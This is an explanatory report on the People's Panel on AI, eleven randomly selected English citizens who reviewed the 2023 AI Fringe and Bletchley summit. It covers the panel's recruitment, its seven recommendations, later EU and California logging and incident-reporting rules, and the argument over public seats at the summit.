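# The People's Panel on AI at the 2023 Bletchley summit

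## How the panel was set up, chosen and run

The People's Panel on AI brought together 11 members of the public from across England, who met in London from 31 October to 3 November 2023 to learn about artificial intelligence and debate how society should govern it. In the same week, the British government held the AI Safety Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on advanced AI. The panel followed the summit from a distance and attended the public events around it, then made seven recommendations to government, industry, civil society and academia. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, organised the panel and has since cited it as evidence that ordinary people belong in such meetings.

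### The summit, the AI Fringe and the organisers

The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Milton Keynes. It dealt with frontier AI, the summit's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models. On the first day the governments published the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of AI and how to cooperate in dealing with them. KCESP, the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public in Cambridge, described the summit as the first global gathering of leaders on the subject, with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and representatives of more than 20 countries talking behind closed doors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry in charge, had four official events beforehand. The British Academy co-hosted one of them, a private roundtable, according to its *Joint statement on the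 AI Safety Summit*. Civil-society groups wrote an open letter objecting to their exclusion.

The AI Fringe was a separate series of public events, held from 30 October to 3 November to complement the summit. Milltown Partners, an advisory firm, ran it with about two dozen partner organisations, including Google DeepMind, Accenture and the Alan Turing Institute. According to AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023), each day had its own theme and most of the talks took place at the British Library. One of the organisers' goals, according to the report they published the following February, was to give a platform to all communities, including historically underrepresented ones. But Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024), a write-up of a talk by one of the panel's organisers, reports that the Fringe ended up inviting mostly businesses and nonprofits and left out the broader public. The panel was an attempt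 to include them.

Jeni Tennison founded Connected by Data in March 2022, less than two years before the panel, through a fellowship from the Shuttleworth Foundation, according to the Mohn Westlake Foundation. She had spent nine years in leadership roles at the Open Data Institute, which promotes open and trustworthy use of data, according to the Bennett Institute's *Dr Jeni Tennison OBE*. In her launch post, *Connected by data*, Tennison (2022) wrote that data and AI were "not working for us at the moment" and that the remedy was to put community at the centre of decisions about them. So the organiser already had a position on public participation before the panel, and it also wrote most of the record of the week. Tim Davies, its research and practice director, sent out bulletins during the panel.

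Other organisations did much of the practical work. Hopkins Van Mil, a social research firm, designed and facilitated the discussions, led by its director, Henrietta Hopkins. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people by lottery, found the members. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) calls the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, the "anchor funder". Two Cambridge bodies, the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery and the Kavli Centre, also funded the panel. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, paid for an independent evaluation. Connected by Data (2024), looking back on the project that March, also lists people from Milltown Partners, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Kavli Centre as members of an advisory group. Several organisations therefore had more than one role. For example,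 Milltown Partners advised on a review of its own event, and the Kavli Centre both funded the panel and hosted one of its sessions.

### Deliberation, sortition and mini-publics

Deliberation is facilitated discussion in which people hear evidence, weigh it together and reach considered judgements. A poll records what people already think, or think on the spot, whereas deliberation gives them information, time and other people's objections before asking for their view. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI*, presented this as a chance to "dig deeper than polling". Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute saw a use for both methods. In a discussion written up by Connected by Data, she said that surveys capture the attitudes of large numbers of people, while deliberation is useful where a policy involves trade-offs that people need to grapple with.

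People disagree about how much agreement deliberation should produce. Open Future describes consensus as the aim. *AI governance*, by DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, sets the threshold at common ground among a supermajority. Hopkins, who ran the People's Panel, wanted members to share their views with each other without all having to agree, and the AI Fringe report says they did not agree on every point.

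Sortition means selection by lottery. A plain lottery works well for a large group, but with a dozen places it can easily produce nine men, or nobody under 50. Organisers therefore usually stratify, which means they set targets for traits such as age and gender in proportion to the population, then draw at random in a way that meets the targets.

A group chosen this way to deliberate on behalf of the wider population is called a mini-public. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly, which the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* defines as a randomly sampled group that explores an issue and makes policy recommendations. Such assemblies tend to be large and slow. Connected by Data called its smaller exercise a deliberative review, meaning a mini-public that follows an event or a document and publishes its own assessment of it.

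### From 490 volunteers to 11 members

Davies reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* that the Sortition Foundation emailed details of the panel to people who had opted in to hear about such opportunities, and that more than 490 of them expressed an interest. The foundation then drew a random stratified sample of 12, about 1 in 41 of the volunteers.

*Let's give people power over AI*, by Tennison and Davies, gives the full list of criteria: age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI, and the region, level of deprivation and rural or urban character of the place where the person lived. Familiarity with AI is an unusual criterion, but it matters for this panel because an invitation to spend a week on AI is likely to appeal most to people who already follow it. The 12 members ranged from people confident that they could explain what AI is and how it works to people who had never thought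 about it. They were aged 22 to 70 and evenly split between men and women.

Targets like these deliberately make the lottery unequal. If, to use invented figures, 300 volunteers felt confident about AI, 40 were complete newcomers and the organisers wanted three of each, a confident volunteer would have a 1 in 100 chance of selection and a newcomer about 1 in 13. The targets also don't fix each person's odds. *Mini-Public Selection* (2023), a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, notes that there are a vast number of ways to draw a panel that meets the same demographic limits, each of which spreads the chances differently among the volunteers.

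The draw could correct for age or region, but only among people who had joined a list, answered an email and could spare four weekdays in London at short notice. Open Future reports that the panel had a higher target for retirees as a result, because they were the people who could come. It also reports a higher target for ethnic minorities, whereas Davies described the panel's ethnic mix as broadly matching the UK population. Both may be true, if the organisers aimed high to be sure of a fair share, but neither account gives figures. The members came from a mix of occupations, and Tennison and Davies mention retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners.

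Sources differ on how many people served. The facilitators, Hopkins Van Mil, announced a plan for 12 members on 11 October in *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), and Davies wrote that 12 people met on Zoom two weeks later. But at the end of the week, Davies (2023) thanked only 11 members in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*: Margaret, Joe, Ollie, June, Sharif, Janet, Elizabeth, Shanti, Ermias, Sallie and Adam. The AI Fringe report lists the same 11. One of the 12 seems to have dropped out, and the pages that still say 12 repeat the original plan.

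Sources also disagree about where the members came from. KCESP wrote that they came from across the UK, but the organiser, Connected by Data, consistently wrote in its bulletins that they came from England. Connected by Data is the better authority because it worked directly with the recruiters. The panel had no members from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, although the summit was a UK government event and the panel's second recommendation concerns the governance of AI across the UK.

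### The Oregon model

Connected by Data took the idea of a deliberative review from Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review. An explainer from the American civic life podcast Future Hindsight, *Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review*, calls it the closest thing the United States has to a citizens' assembly, but says it works in a fundamentally different way from Ireland's. Oregon's review is meant for other voters, while the Irish assembly recommends policies to parliament.

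Oregonians vote directly on some laws through ballot measures, and much of what they hear about a measure comes from the campaigns for and against it. The review brings together roughly two dozen randomly selected voters for several days. They question both campaigns, hear from independent experts, and write a one-page statement of what they learned, with the strongest reasons on each side. The state prints the statement in the official pamphlet it sends to voters before the election.

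The People's Panel kept the lottery, the short and intensive timetable, the questioning of witnesses and the public verdict, but it reviewed a conference and a summit instead of a ballot measure. The members faced five days of talks on dozens of subjects and a summit whose main document did not exist when they first met. Unlike a ballot measure, this gave them no fixed text to approve or reject, so they had to work out what their verdict would be about.

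The witnesses also differed from those in Oregon, where the organisers arrange for the two sides to appear before the panel. Most of the speakers in London had come to address a conference, and the panel sat in the audience. This saved a great deal of money and work, and Open Future counts the Fringe's budget and set-up among the conditions for the panel's success. It also meant that much of what the members heard depended on the Fringe programme.

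Perhaps most importantly, the panel had no equivalent of the voters' pamphlet, because no official body had undertaken to publish its conclusions or respond to them. Connected by Data had to find readers itself, through email bulletins and a presentation on the last day. Its final report on the project, *Involving the public in AI policymaking*, argues that future summits and conferences should build in such reviews, so that mini-publics can "observe, interrogate and publicly review" what goes on.

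### The week in London

The members first met on Wednesday 25 October, in a two-hour Zoom session. The organisers had contacted each of them by phone or email, depending on how comfortable they were online. Some had planned holidays with ChatGPT or used AI at work, and others had never used an AI tool. When the members were asked which issues were already on their minds, they mentioned healthcare (the source of many of their positive examples), social media algorithms, manipulated information, jobs, and the danger of AI getting into the wrong hands. Some preferred to wait until they knew more before answering.

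According to Tennison and Davies, over the days that followed the members were to summarise what they learned, assess it against their hopes and expectations, imagine how the public might take part in decisions about AI, and make recommendations.

On Tuesday 31 October they travelled to London and began with AI they already knew: social media, smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery. This starting point was deliberate, because everyone in the room had experience of such systems, including people who would have had nothing to say about frontier AI. In the afternoon they went to the British Library for their first Fringe sessions. Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* lists the speakers as Nick Clegg of Meta, the *Financial Times* journalist Madhumita Murgia, and the computer scientist Sir Nigel Shadbolt with the Conservative MP Chloe Smith, who together discussed why a conversation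 about AI safety was needed. Neff (2023), who was also in the audience, recorded the Shadbolt and Smith session in *AI Safety Summit Diary*. Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, helped the panel reflect for an hour at the end of the day.

On the morning of Wednesday 1 November, the most practical day, the members tried out generative AI tools, which produce text or images on request. One group asked ChatGPT who the prime minister was, and it answered that, as of January 2022, it was Boris Johnson. Johnson had left office more than a year before, and Rishi Sunak was hosting the summit that day. The mistake showed the members that the model had been trained on data up to a certain date and had no live information. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*, Davies called this one of the big surprises for many of them.

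They then visited the Hopes and Fears Lab, a travelling Kavli Centre project in which members of the public and scientists have timed 15-minute conversations across cardboard tables. The panel had its own session, on AI and health, work, creativity and truth. KCESP reports that several members named these conversations as a highlight of the week. Unlike at a typical conference, members could interrupt a scientist to ask what a word meant.

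Later that day the panel attended a Fringe session called "Public Voice and AI", where its members asked from the floor whether the discussion shouldn't start with what is good for society and only then turn to technology. They spent the evening trying to do this in small groups, which wrote opening questions such as "How do we want to work?" and "Do we need school and education?" instead of asking how daily life must change to make room for AI. Meanwhile, the governments at Bletchley Park had published their declaration.

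On Thursday 2 November the panel first attended a Fringe session on the future of work. According to MCTD's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023), the programme described it as a discussion of how AI would change the skills people need. The panel then went to the offices of Digital Catapult, a technology innovation centre, and watched livestream recordings of the previous day's closing plenary, in which the summit's working groups reported their conclusions.

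This was the closest that the panel came to the summit. Its members never entered Bletchley Park, and they saw the working groups' reports but not the groups at work. Tennison and Davies later wrote that the members "watched the livestream of the AI Safety Summit itself", which is accurate but could suggest more access than they had. Everything else they knew about the summit came from documents such as the Bletchley Declaration, updates from the organisers, and speakers who had been there. The panel commented on both the Fringe and the summit but attended only the Fringe, and Connected by Data's own descriptions of the exercise reflect this imbalance. One calls it a deliberative review of the Fringe, while *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) calls it a review of both.

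Back at the British Library on Thursday, the members had their own session with four outside experts on what government, industry, academia and civil society should each do about AI. They were Katie Arthur of DSIT, Martin Tisné of the philanthropic group Luminate, Jack Stilgoe of the research programme Responsible AI UK, and Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work. It was a strong group, but nobody in it worked for an AI company. The members heard from industry mainly by listening to Fringe speakers such as Clegg, so they had less chance to press companies than to press the companies' critics. Stilgoe had also praised the panel from the platform the day before.

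They then went to a Fringe panel about protecting democratic institutions. One of its speakers, the former Dutch member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, had raised the idea of putting randomly selected citizens on AI advisory bodies at the summit on Wednesday. At the end of the day, each member wrote a "postcard from the future" describing life in 2028 if AI had gone well. Members therefore considered aims before remedies, which was useful because they had to write recommendations the next morning.

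The members spent the whole morning of Friday 3 November drafting their recommendations and a short review of the Fringe and the summit, which they divided into what they had been glad to hear and what they had wanted to hear more about. At 13:30 they presented the results to an audience in the room and online at Friends House, the Quaker centre in Euston. People from techUK (the industry's trade association), Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google responded. Davies then asked the audience whether they could commit to championing any of the recommendations, and how they might involve the public in their own work.

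The panel members presented their seven recommendations themselves, and these were public that afternoon. Accounts of the reasoning behind them came later and were written by other people. Hopkins Van Mil typed up the flip charts, transcribed the sessions and produced a summary of findings, which Davies (2023) circulated on 17 November in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*. A chapter on the panel, edited by Connected by Data, followed in the AI Fringe report in February 2024.

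## The seven recommendations and the panel's view of the summit

The list that Davies published on 3 November is under 250 words long. It has no deadlines or sums of money and, for most items, no indication of who should act. Four of the seven items (1, 2, 5 and 6) are about who should take part in decisions on AI. This may be partly because the organisers had asked members to imagine how the public might be involved. The other three items deal with awareness, work and transparency.

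### Recommendations 1 to 3: governance and awareness

In Recommendation 1, the panel called for a global governing body for AI, made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, with regulatory collaboration that includes the global south. Companies would not be represented unless their staff count as impartial experts. The panel did not say whether the body would make binding rules or only coordinate national ones, and governments would find binding rules much harder to accept. It also did not say how to choose a few citizens to represent the whole world.

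Recommendation 2 would place citizens "at the heart of decision making" on AI in the UK. Roundtables of scientists, researchers, ethicists, civil society, academia and industry would supply evidence to government and citizens. The published versions differ on who then decides. In the panel's wording, government and citizens "work with roundtables on decisions", so experts and companies still have a hand in the outcome. In the version by Tennison and Davies, government and citizens decide together. The chapter on the panel in the AI Fringe report refers to citizen representation in policy formation and "meaningful opportunities for influence", which is much weaker than deciding. None of the three versions covers disagreement between citizens and government. If citizens wanted to ban facial recognition in shops and ministers refused, the ministers would prevail unless the law changed.

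In recommendation 3, the panel called for raising awareness of AI in classrooms, homes, workplaces and communities, covering its opportunities as well as risks such as addiction to social media. The AI Fringe chapter assigns this job to governments. One member, who thought education should start young, pointed out that teachers would need money and time and asked where the money would come from, but the list of recommendations doesn't identify a source.

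The members' discussions suggest that they wanted more than publicity. The government's summary of its pre-summit meetings reported concerns that public scepticism and fear were holding back AI adoption, and Davies thought it hinted at a campaign about AI's benefits. After the panel's first day, Davies argued that people who learn more may come to trust some technologies more and others less. By that reasoning, an awareness programme could succeed by making people warier of a bad product.

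### Recommendation 4: retraining and the "tax pot"

In Recommendation 4, the panel called for a safe transition to working alongside AI, with training so that nobody is left behind. It suggested a "tax pot" for training and reskilling, funded by employers, as one way to pay for this. No other recommendation includes a source of funding. Connected by Data quotes an attendee at the presentation who liked the idea for being "specific and tangible", but Tennison and Davies left it out when they restated the recommendations.

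The economic case for a shared fund is reasonable. A firm that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor that doesn't, and a firm that is making people redundant has little reason to prepare them for jobs elsewhere. If every employer has to pay in, no firm gains by avoiding the cost. Britain already had a similar mechanism in its apprenticeship levy on large employers. The academics' chapter of the AI Fringe report also called for retraining, but suggested government incentives or new training rules.

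It is difficult to choose what to base the contributions on. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each employer paid 1% of its wage bill. A company with £10 million in wages would pay £100,000 a year. If it then replaced 40% of its staff with software and its wage bill fell in proportion, it would pay £60,000, just when those workers needed retraining. A levy on AI spending would avoid this, but it would be hard to define when AI comes bundled with ordinary office software, and it would also charge employers that adopted AI without cutting jobs.

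The panel did not choose between these options or say who could draw on the money. Members had worried about job losses in the creative industries, where many people are self-employed and have no employer to pay in for them. The plan also depends on there being other work to retrain for. One member described the aim as "moving the workforce into a different area", but the panel did not specify which area. The government has since consulted the public on skills. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026), produced with DSIT's support, reports on a public dialogue about the subject, though its findings do not represent government policy.

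### Recommendations 5 and 6: a lasting panel and a shared vision

Recommendation 5 was to continue the national conversation on AI and keep the People's Panel as part of it. The members compared themselves to jurors, whom the state already trusts with "life-impacting and significant decisions". The comparison supports the claim that ordinary people can handle serious questions, but it is a weaker argument for keeping the same people, because a jury disbands after its case. After a year of briefings, the same 11 members would have more expertise but less in common with the public they were supposed to reflect. Replacing some of them by lottery each year would help, but the panel didn't mention it.

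Recommendation 6 is the vaguest. The panel wanted "inclusive collaboration" to set out a vision of life in which AI is used to "enhance and balance human needs". Few people would object to that, and the panel did not explain which needs should be balanced against which. The AI Fringe chapter presents the recommendation as the panel's main challenge to governments, meaning that AI should not serve industry's priorities alone.

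The recommendation makes more sense given that members had asked at the "Public Voice and AI" session whether to start from what is good for society instead of from technology. Helena Hollis, a social researcher at Connected by Data, argued in Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* that the starting point affects who can join in, because only certain people can answer a question about what AI can do, but anybody can answer one about what sort of life they want. Jack Stilgoe, who spoke at the same Fringe session, had similarly proposed that August that AI be judged by asking who will benefit, who will lose out and whether the technology is reversible.

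One problem with starting from social needs is that people can't easily ask for things they don't know are possible. After meeting scientists at the Hopes and Fears Lab, panel members told Davies that they better understood the potential and limits of AI in medicine. One concluded that where the data is missing, AI can't do better than an existing doctor. What members wanted from medical AI depended on learning what it could do, so social needs and AI's capabilities probably have to be considered together.

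### Recommendation 7: the flight recorder

The last recommendation was for stakeholders to act "with transparency at all times". The panel's example was a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which would protect intellectual property but could be "shared openly when things go wrong". The example is much narrower than the principle, since investigators normally open a flight recorder only after something has gone wrong.

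The AI Fringe chapter describes the recorder as a "tamper-proof audit trail of private activity", which investigators and inquiries could consult if the public interest called for it. Unlike in the panel's wording, investigators would see the record instead of everyone, and they might not need proof that anything had gone wrong. Someone would have to decide what the public interest was, and neither text gives that power to a court, a regulator or anyone else.

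Neither text specifies what to log. For a model in use, a log would most obviously include the time, the model's version, the user's input, the model's output and any action it took. But "private activity" could also cover the company's own conduct, such as test results, staff warnings and the decision to release the model. An inquiry might need both kinds of record, because a log of conversations could show that a chatbot gave a user dangerous advice, but not whether the company had known that it might.

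The tamper-proofing is fairly easy. Software can give each log entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so that changing an old entry alters every fingerprint after it. If the company deposits the latest fingerprint with an outside body each day, investigators can later check whether anyone has rewritten the log. The outside body never sees the entries, which helps protect intellectual property. Investigators who open the log can see how the model behaved without getting its code or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The method can't reveal events the company never recorded.

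A bigger problem is knowing when to investigate, because many of the harms that worried the panel are not obvious in the way a plane crash is. If social media damages people's mental health, it does so over many ordinary sessions, none of which would prompt an investigation on its own. Researchers might find the pattern by studying logs in bulk, but they would need access to a great deal of personal data, which the members also wanted to protect.

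### Logging and incident-reporting rules in 2026

Laws in Europe and California now address some of the same issues as the panel's recommendations. They developed separately from the panel, and the EU was already working on its AI Act when the members met.

The nearest equivalent to the flight recorder is *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, the log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. These rules are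 not yet in force. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026).

Incident reporting is further along. Under the EU AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose what the EU calls systemic risk must document serious incidents and report them to its AI Office without undue delay. That duty began in August 2025, and the office gained its enforcement powers a year later. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

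California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. The report need only state the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The state will start publishing summaries in 2027, but they will be anonymised, so readers won't know which models were involved (Johnson, 2025). The panel wanted more open sharing than the law requires.

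Another weakness of incident reports is that the company writes them afterwards, once it has decided that the event qualifies. A flight recorder is meant to avoid this by running all the time, before anyone knows which events will matter. Neither the EU's incident rule nor California's requires a continuous, tamper-proof log. California's rule is also limited to extreme events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so it would not apply to most of the everyday harms that the panel discussed.

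### Red lines, penalties and hopes for 2028

The seven recommendations leave out some of the members' firmest views, including the red lines for AI that they discussed during the week. The AI Fringe chapter lists the members' views that AI should not increase inequality or division in society, use profiling in ways that undermine equality, abuse personal data, or replace human interaction where that is the best option for society. The facilitators' findings, which Davies summarised, also include the view that AI should not replace people in critical roles such as judges and jurors. A regulator could apply only this last limit more or less as it stands, because the others depend on contested judgements, such as when human interaction is best for society.

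Social media was the members' main example of harm that AI was already causing. They worried about its effects on mental health and about misinformation, and one member wanted "full disclosure" of the platforms' algorithms. The AI Fringe chapter claims that current social media platforms frequently risk crossing the red lines. Yet social media appears in the recommendations only as a risk for people to learn about, which puts the burden on users instead of requiring disclosure from the companies.

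The members also wanted binding law, with consequences for companies that broke it. They looked to the EU and asked why the UK was not doing more. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one said. The seven recommendations mention regulation only once, in the item on a global body, and don't mention penalties, so a minister could accept them all without committing to a new offence or fine.

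The members' "postcards from the future" show that they were not hostile to AI. Connected by Data's published summary of these visions of 2028 includes individual tuition, progress in cancer research, automated cars, better harvests and less hunger, and more autonomy for people with limited mobility. Members also hoped that people would spend less time on screens. Some of the hopes, such as affordable housing through better analysis of land use and better inheritance policies, depend on politics at least as much as on AI. Even in this good future, some people had lost their jobs to AI, and the members wanted society not to forget them.

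### The panel's verdict on the summit and the Fringe

In their review of the week, the members liked the attention to creative industries, education, jobs and elections, and the emphasis on regulation and governance. They welcomed the Bletchley Declaration's acknowledgement that AI safety matters, and the comparisons with nuclear and airline safety. They also appreciated hearing about the politics of AI and learning that not everyone thinks the technology is a good idea.

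Panel members wanted to hear more about climate change, the power technologists hold and who should hold it, and how citizens should be involved. On climate, they found the Fringe's examples of useful AI very limited, and one member doubted that people were using AI "in the right ways". They also wanted to hear more about current harms, particularly through social media, and about practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction.

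The panel spent much of its week on everyday AI, but it also asked for protection against weapons of mass destruction and complained that it had heard too little about practical safeguards. It therefore did not simply side against the summit's safety agenda, although its other complaints fit a familiar criticism that the summit dwelt on remote catastrophes at the expense of present problems. The industry chapter of the AI Fringe report makes a version of this criticism. It describes existential risks as important but outside the public's sphere of influence, and argues that everyday experience does more to shape people's opinions.

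The review is weaker as evidence of what the summit neglected. It doesn't separate the summit from the Fringe, and the members could not know what the summit's working groups discussed in private. The Bletchley Declaration did mention current harms. A passage reproduced in *After the Summit* (2023), a paper in the University of Southampton's repository, acknowledges significant risks in daily life and the need to address fairness, bias, privacy and other issues. But the passage is a general list with no specific remedies, and the members could reasonably want more.

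The AI Fringe chapter, which Connected by Data edited, leaves out two of the panel's requests, one on climate change and one on AI as a weapon of mass destruction. It covers trust, education, social media, work and regulation. A policymaker who read only that chapter would not have known that the panel wanted stronger protection against catastrophic misuse.

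## The argument over a place for the public inside the summit

The panel complained that it had heard too little about how to involve citizens in decisions on AI. Davies reported this and asked whether the public could help set the agenda of the next summits, in South Korea and France. Connected by Data wants members of the public to observe, question and review such meetings. The British government had planned a different kind of event, and its critics disagreed about the remedy.

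### The case for the people affected

Connected by Data distinguishes knowing how a technology works from judging how people should use it. Tennison and Davies hold that the moral authority to make that judgement belongs to the people affected, not to the firms that sell or install the technology. One of their examples is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen. People may accept it when it sends patrols to streets with many recent burglaries, but reject it when it leads to more stop and search in neighbourhoods with large ethnic minority communities. The software could be equally accurate in both cases, so testing its accuracy wouldn't settle which uses are acceptable.

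Tennison and Davies also distrust the idea that only AI's creators understand its effects, because that idea lets the creators set the terms on which everyone else uses and regulates it. Ordinary users sometimes know what the experts have missed. They cite the Post Office's Horizon computer system, which wasn't AI. Branch managers reported that its accounts were wrong, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them instead of believing them.

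The last part of the case is about trust. According to the essay, the panel members mainly felt fear at the start and became more hopeful as they learned what current systems can't do. A publicity campaign about AI's benefits would leave out the information that reassured them. But the organisers observed this change in only 11 people, so it is weak evidence about the wider public. The campaign for a Citizens' Track has since made the argument more forcefully, warning in its executive summary, reproduced in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, that AI governance without meaningful public engagement will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash.

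One part of the essay is in some tension with the demand for the public to have a place at summits. Tennison and Davies think that decisions about AI in workplaces, schools and hospitals need local conversations because they depend heavily on local details. Nobody at Bletchley Park was deciding what a particular school should do. Their argument applies to a summit only if the governments there were also making value judgements.

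### Seats for organisations and seats for citizens

On Monday 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data coordinated it with the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, and the digital rights group Open Rights Group. According to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, the signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They called the summit a "closed door event" and said it was preoccupied with remote risks from systems whose makers were trying to shape the rules. They wanted it to consider people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode, and they asked for the communities most exposed to such harms to have a "powerful say and equal seat at the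 table".

This was a demand to include affected communities and a wider range of expertise. Connected by Data was also pressing that week for the inclusion of citizens chosen by lottery, but this was a separate demand, and a government could grant either one and refuse the other. A union has members, a mandate and years of experience with the subject. Eleven people drawn by lottery have none of these, but they owe nothing to any organisation and are meant to resemble the population.

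The government invited some civil-society groups, but those groups agreed with the critics that it had invited too few. Attendees including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience signed the AI Now Institute's statement, *As leaders look to international dialogues*. The AI Now Institute had also signed the open letter. The attendees wrote that the government had invited only a small subset of the groups working on AI, and that they could not speak for all the communities AI affects.

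Inside the summit, Marietje Schaake raised the idea of including citizens. The month before, in *AI Summit Press Release* (2023), issued by the campaign group The Citizens, she had urged governments to hear from more experts and more people already affected by AI. At Bletchley Park she chaired the roundtable on risks from integrating frontier AI into society. Connected by Data reported the next day that she had highlighted calls for randomly selected citizens on AI advisory bodies. The official record, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), makes a weaker recommendation, that governments include "a wide cross section of citizens, including young people", for example on advisory boards. It doesn't mention random selection, so a minister could choose the citizens.

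Both accounts may be accurate, since officials were condensing a long discussion into six bullet points. But even the stronger version concerns advisory boards, which could work all year round, rather than citizens attending summits. Another of the eight roundtables, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, recorded a need to hear from the public but didn't suggest how.

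Schaake was fairly positive about the event afterwards. In *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, she said that civil-society representatives had been a key part of it and that the programme had given a lot of room to present-day risks such as discrimination and disinformation. She hoped this would reassure worried campaigners a little. She had also signed the attendees' statement.

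### The organisers' case for a focused meeting

The UK government wanted the summit to focus mainly on the safety of frontier AI. In its discussion paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, it promised a "focused and deep discussion" that would complement other international work. By the government's count, about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended.

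Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was the prime minister's representative for the summit, explained the thinking to MPs on 8 November, in a session transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). His main argument was urgency. OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected models with 10 to 100 times that investment, or $600 million to $6 billion, in 2024. Neither governments nor the developers could say in advance what such models would be able to do, so he thought it important to hold the summit before they came out.

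He could point to the Bletchley Declaration, signed by twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and to an agreement by nine developers to let governments test new models for extreme risks before release. The testing agreement came out of a restricted session on the second day. The hosts left China out of that session because the countries taking part relied on long-standing security cooperation. They would hardly have admitted members of the public to a session they could not open to a major power.

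Clifford didn't draw that conclusion. He didn't defend the size of the summit or discuss a role for ordinary citizens, and the MPs didn't ask him about one. In his evidence, he mentioned the public mainly as people whom testing should protect and reassure. That is a coherent alternative to Connected by Data's account of trust. Most people trust aircraft without having discussed them, because they believe that somebody competent has checked them.

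He also rejected the charge that the summit had ignored everyday harms. One session opened with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. But he told the MPs that countries still disagreed about how far bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues. This is the best evidence in the transcript for Tennison and Davies's argument. Testing can show how biased a model is, but the summit's guests were also making a value judgement about what "safety" ought to cover.

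Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who appeared with Clifford, answered the question about groups that felt left out. He thought reports of a split between campaigners on present harms and those on existential risk were "massively oversold". The list of attendees gives his view some support, because it included both the Algorithmic Justice League, which works on bias, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks. When he described how the government chose its guests, he mentioned countries, civil-society organisations, academics, universities and companies, but not citizens.

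Other defenders of the summit mostly defended its subject. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the summit a substantive contribution to global AI governance, and UKTN's guest article *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) argued that it was right to focus on frontier risks. Someone could accept this and still want citizens at the summit, and the panel itself had asked for more on safeguards against AI as a weapon of mass destruction.

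### What the government counted as public engagement

The government answered the complaint about access by saying it had consulted widely beforehand. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledges that places were limited and describes a "truly inclusive public dialogue" before the summit. Its count of 24 events goes well beyond the four official ones and includes roundtables with business leaders, venture capital firms and think tanks. The partners included the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK. Hundreds of people and organisations took part, and more joined online question-and-answer sessions.

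Almost all of this consultation was with people who already had a professional interest in AI. In City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan*, a member of the House of Lords described asking the minister for AI how the government planned to involve the public. The minister cited the pre-summit events and two earlier consultations, each with just over 400 responses. The peer noted that the only parts of the pre-summit programme open to the public were question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn.

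According to the official summary, participants in the government's own events also suggested that citizen engagement was central to gathering representative information, and that ministers should hear public views when responding to advances in AI. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, told the panel on 3 November that "we haven't heard enough from the people". techUK had been one of the government's partners in the dialogue.

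### A fringe, an independent assembly or stronger organisations

The organisers of the AI Fringe held a separate event, which offered a way to widen the discussion without changing the summit. The AI Fringe report credits the event with bringing in diverse voices and extending the debate beyond frontier safety. The advantages of a parallel event are that it needs no diplomatic agreement about its agenda, can admit people whom a host government would not, and still lets ministers negotiate in private.

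The panel lacked docking, a formal or informal connection between a citizens' deliberation and a body that makes or shapes decisions. The governments published the Bletchley Declaration on Wednesday and the panel presented its recommendations on Friday, too late to alter the text.

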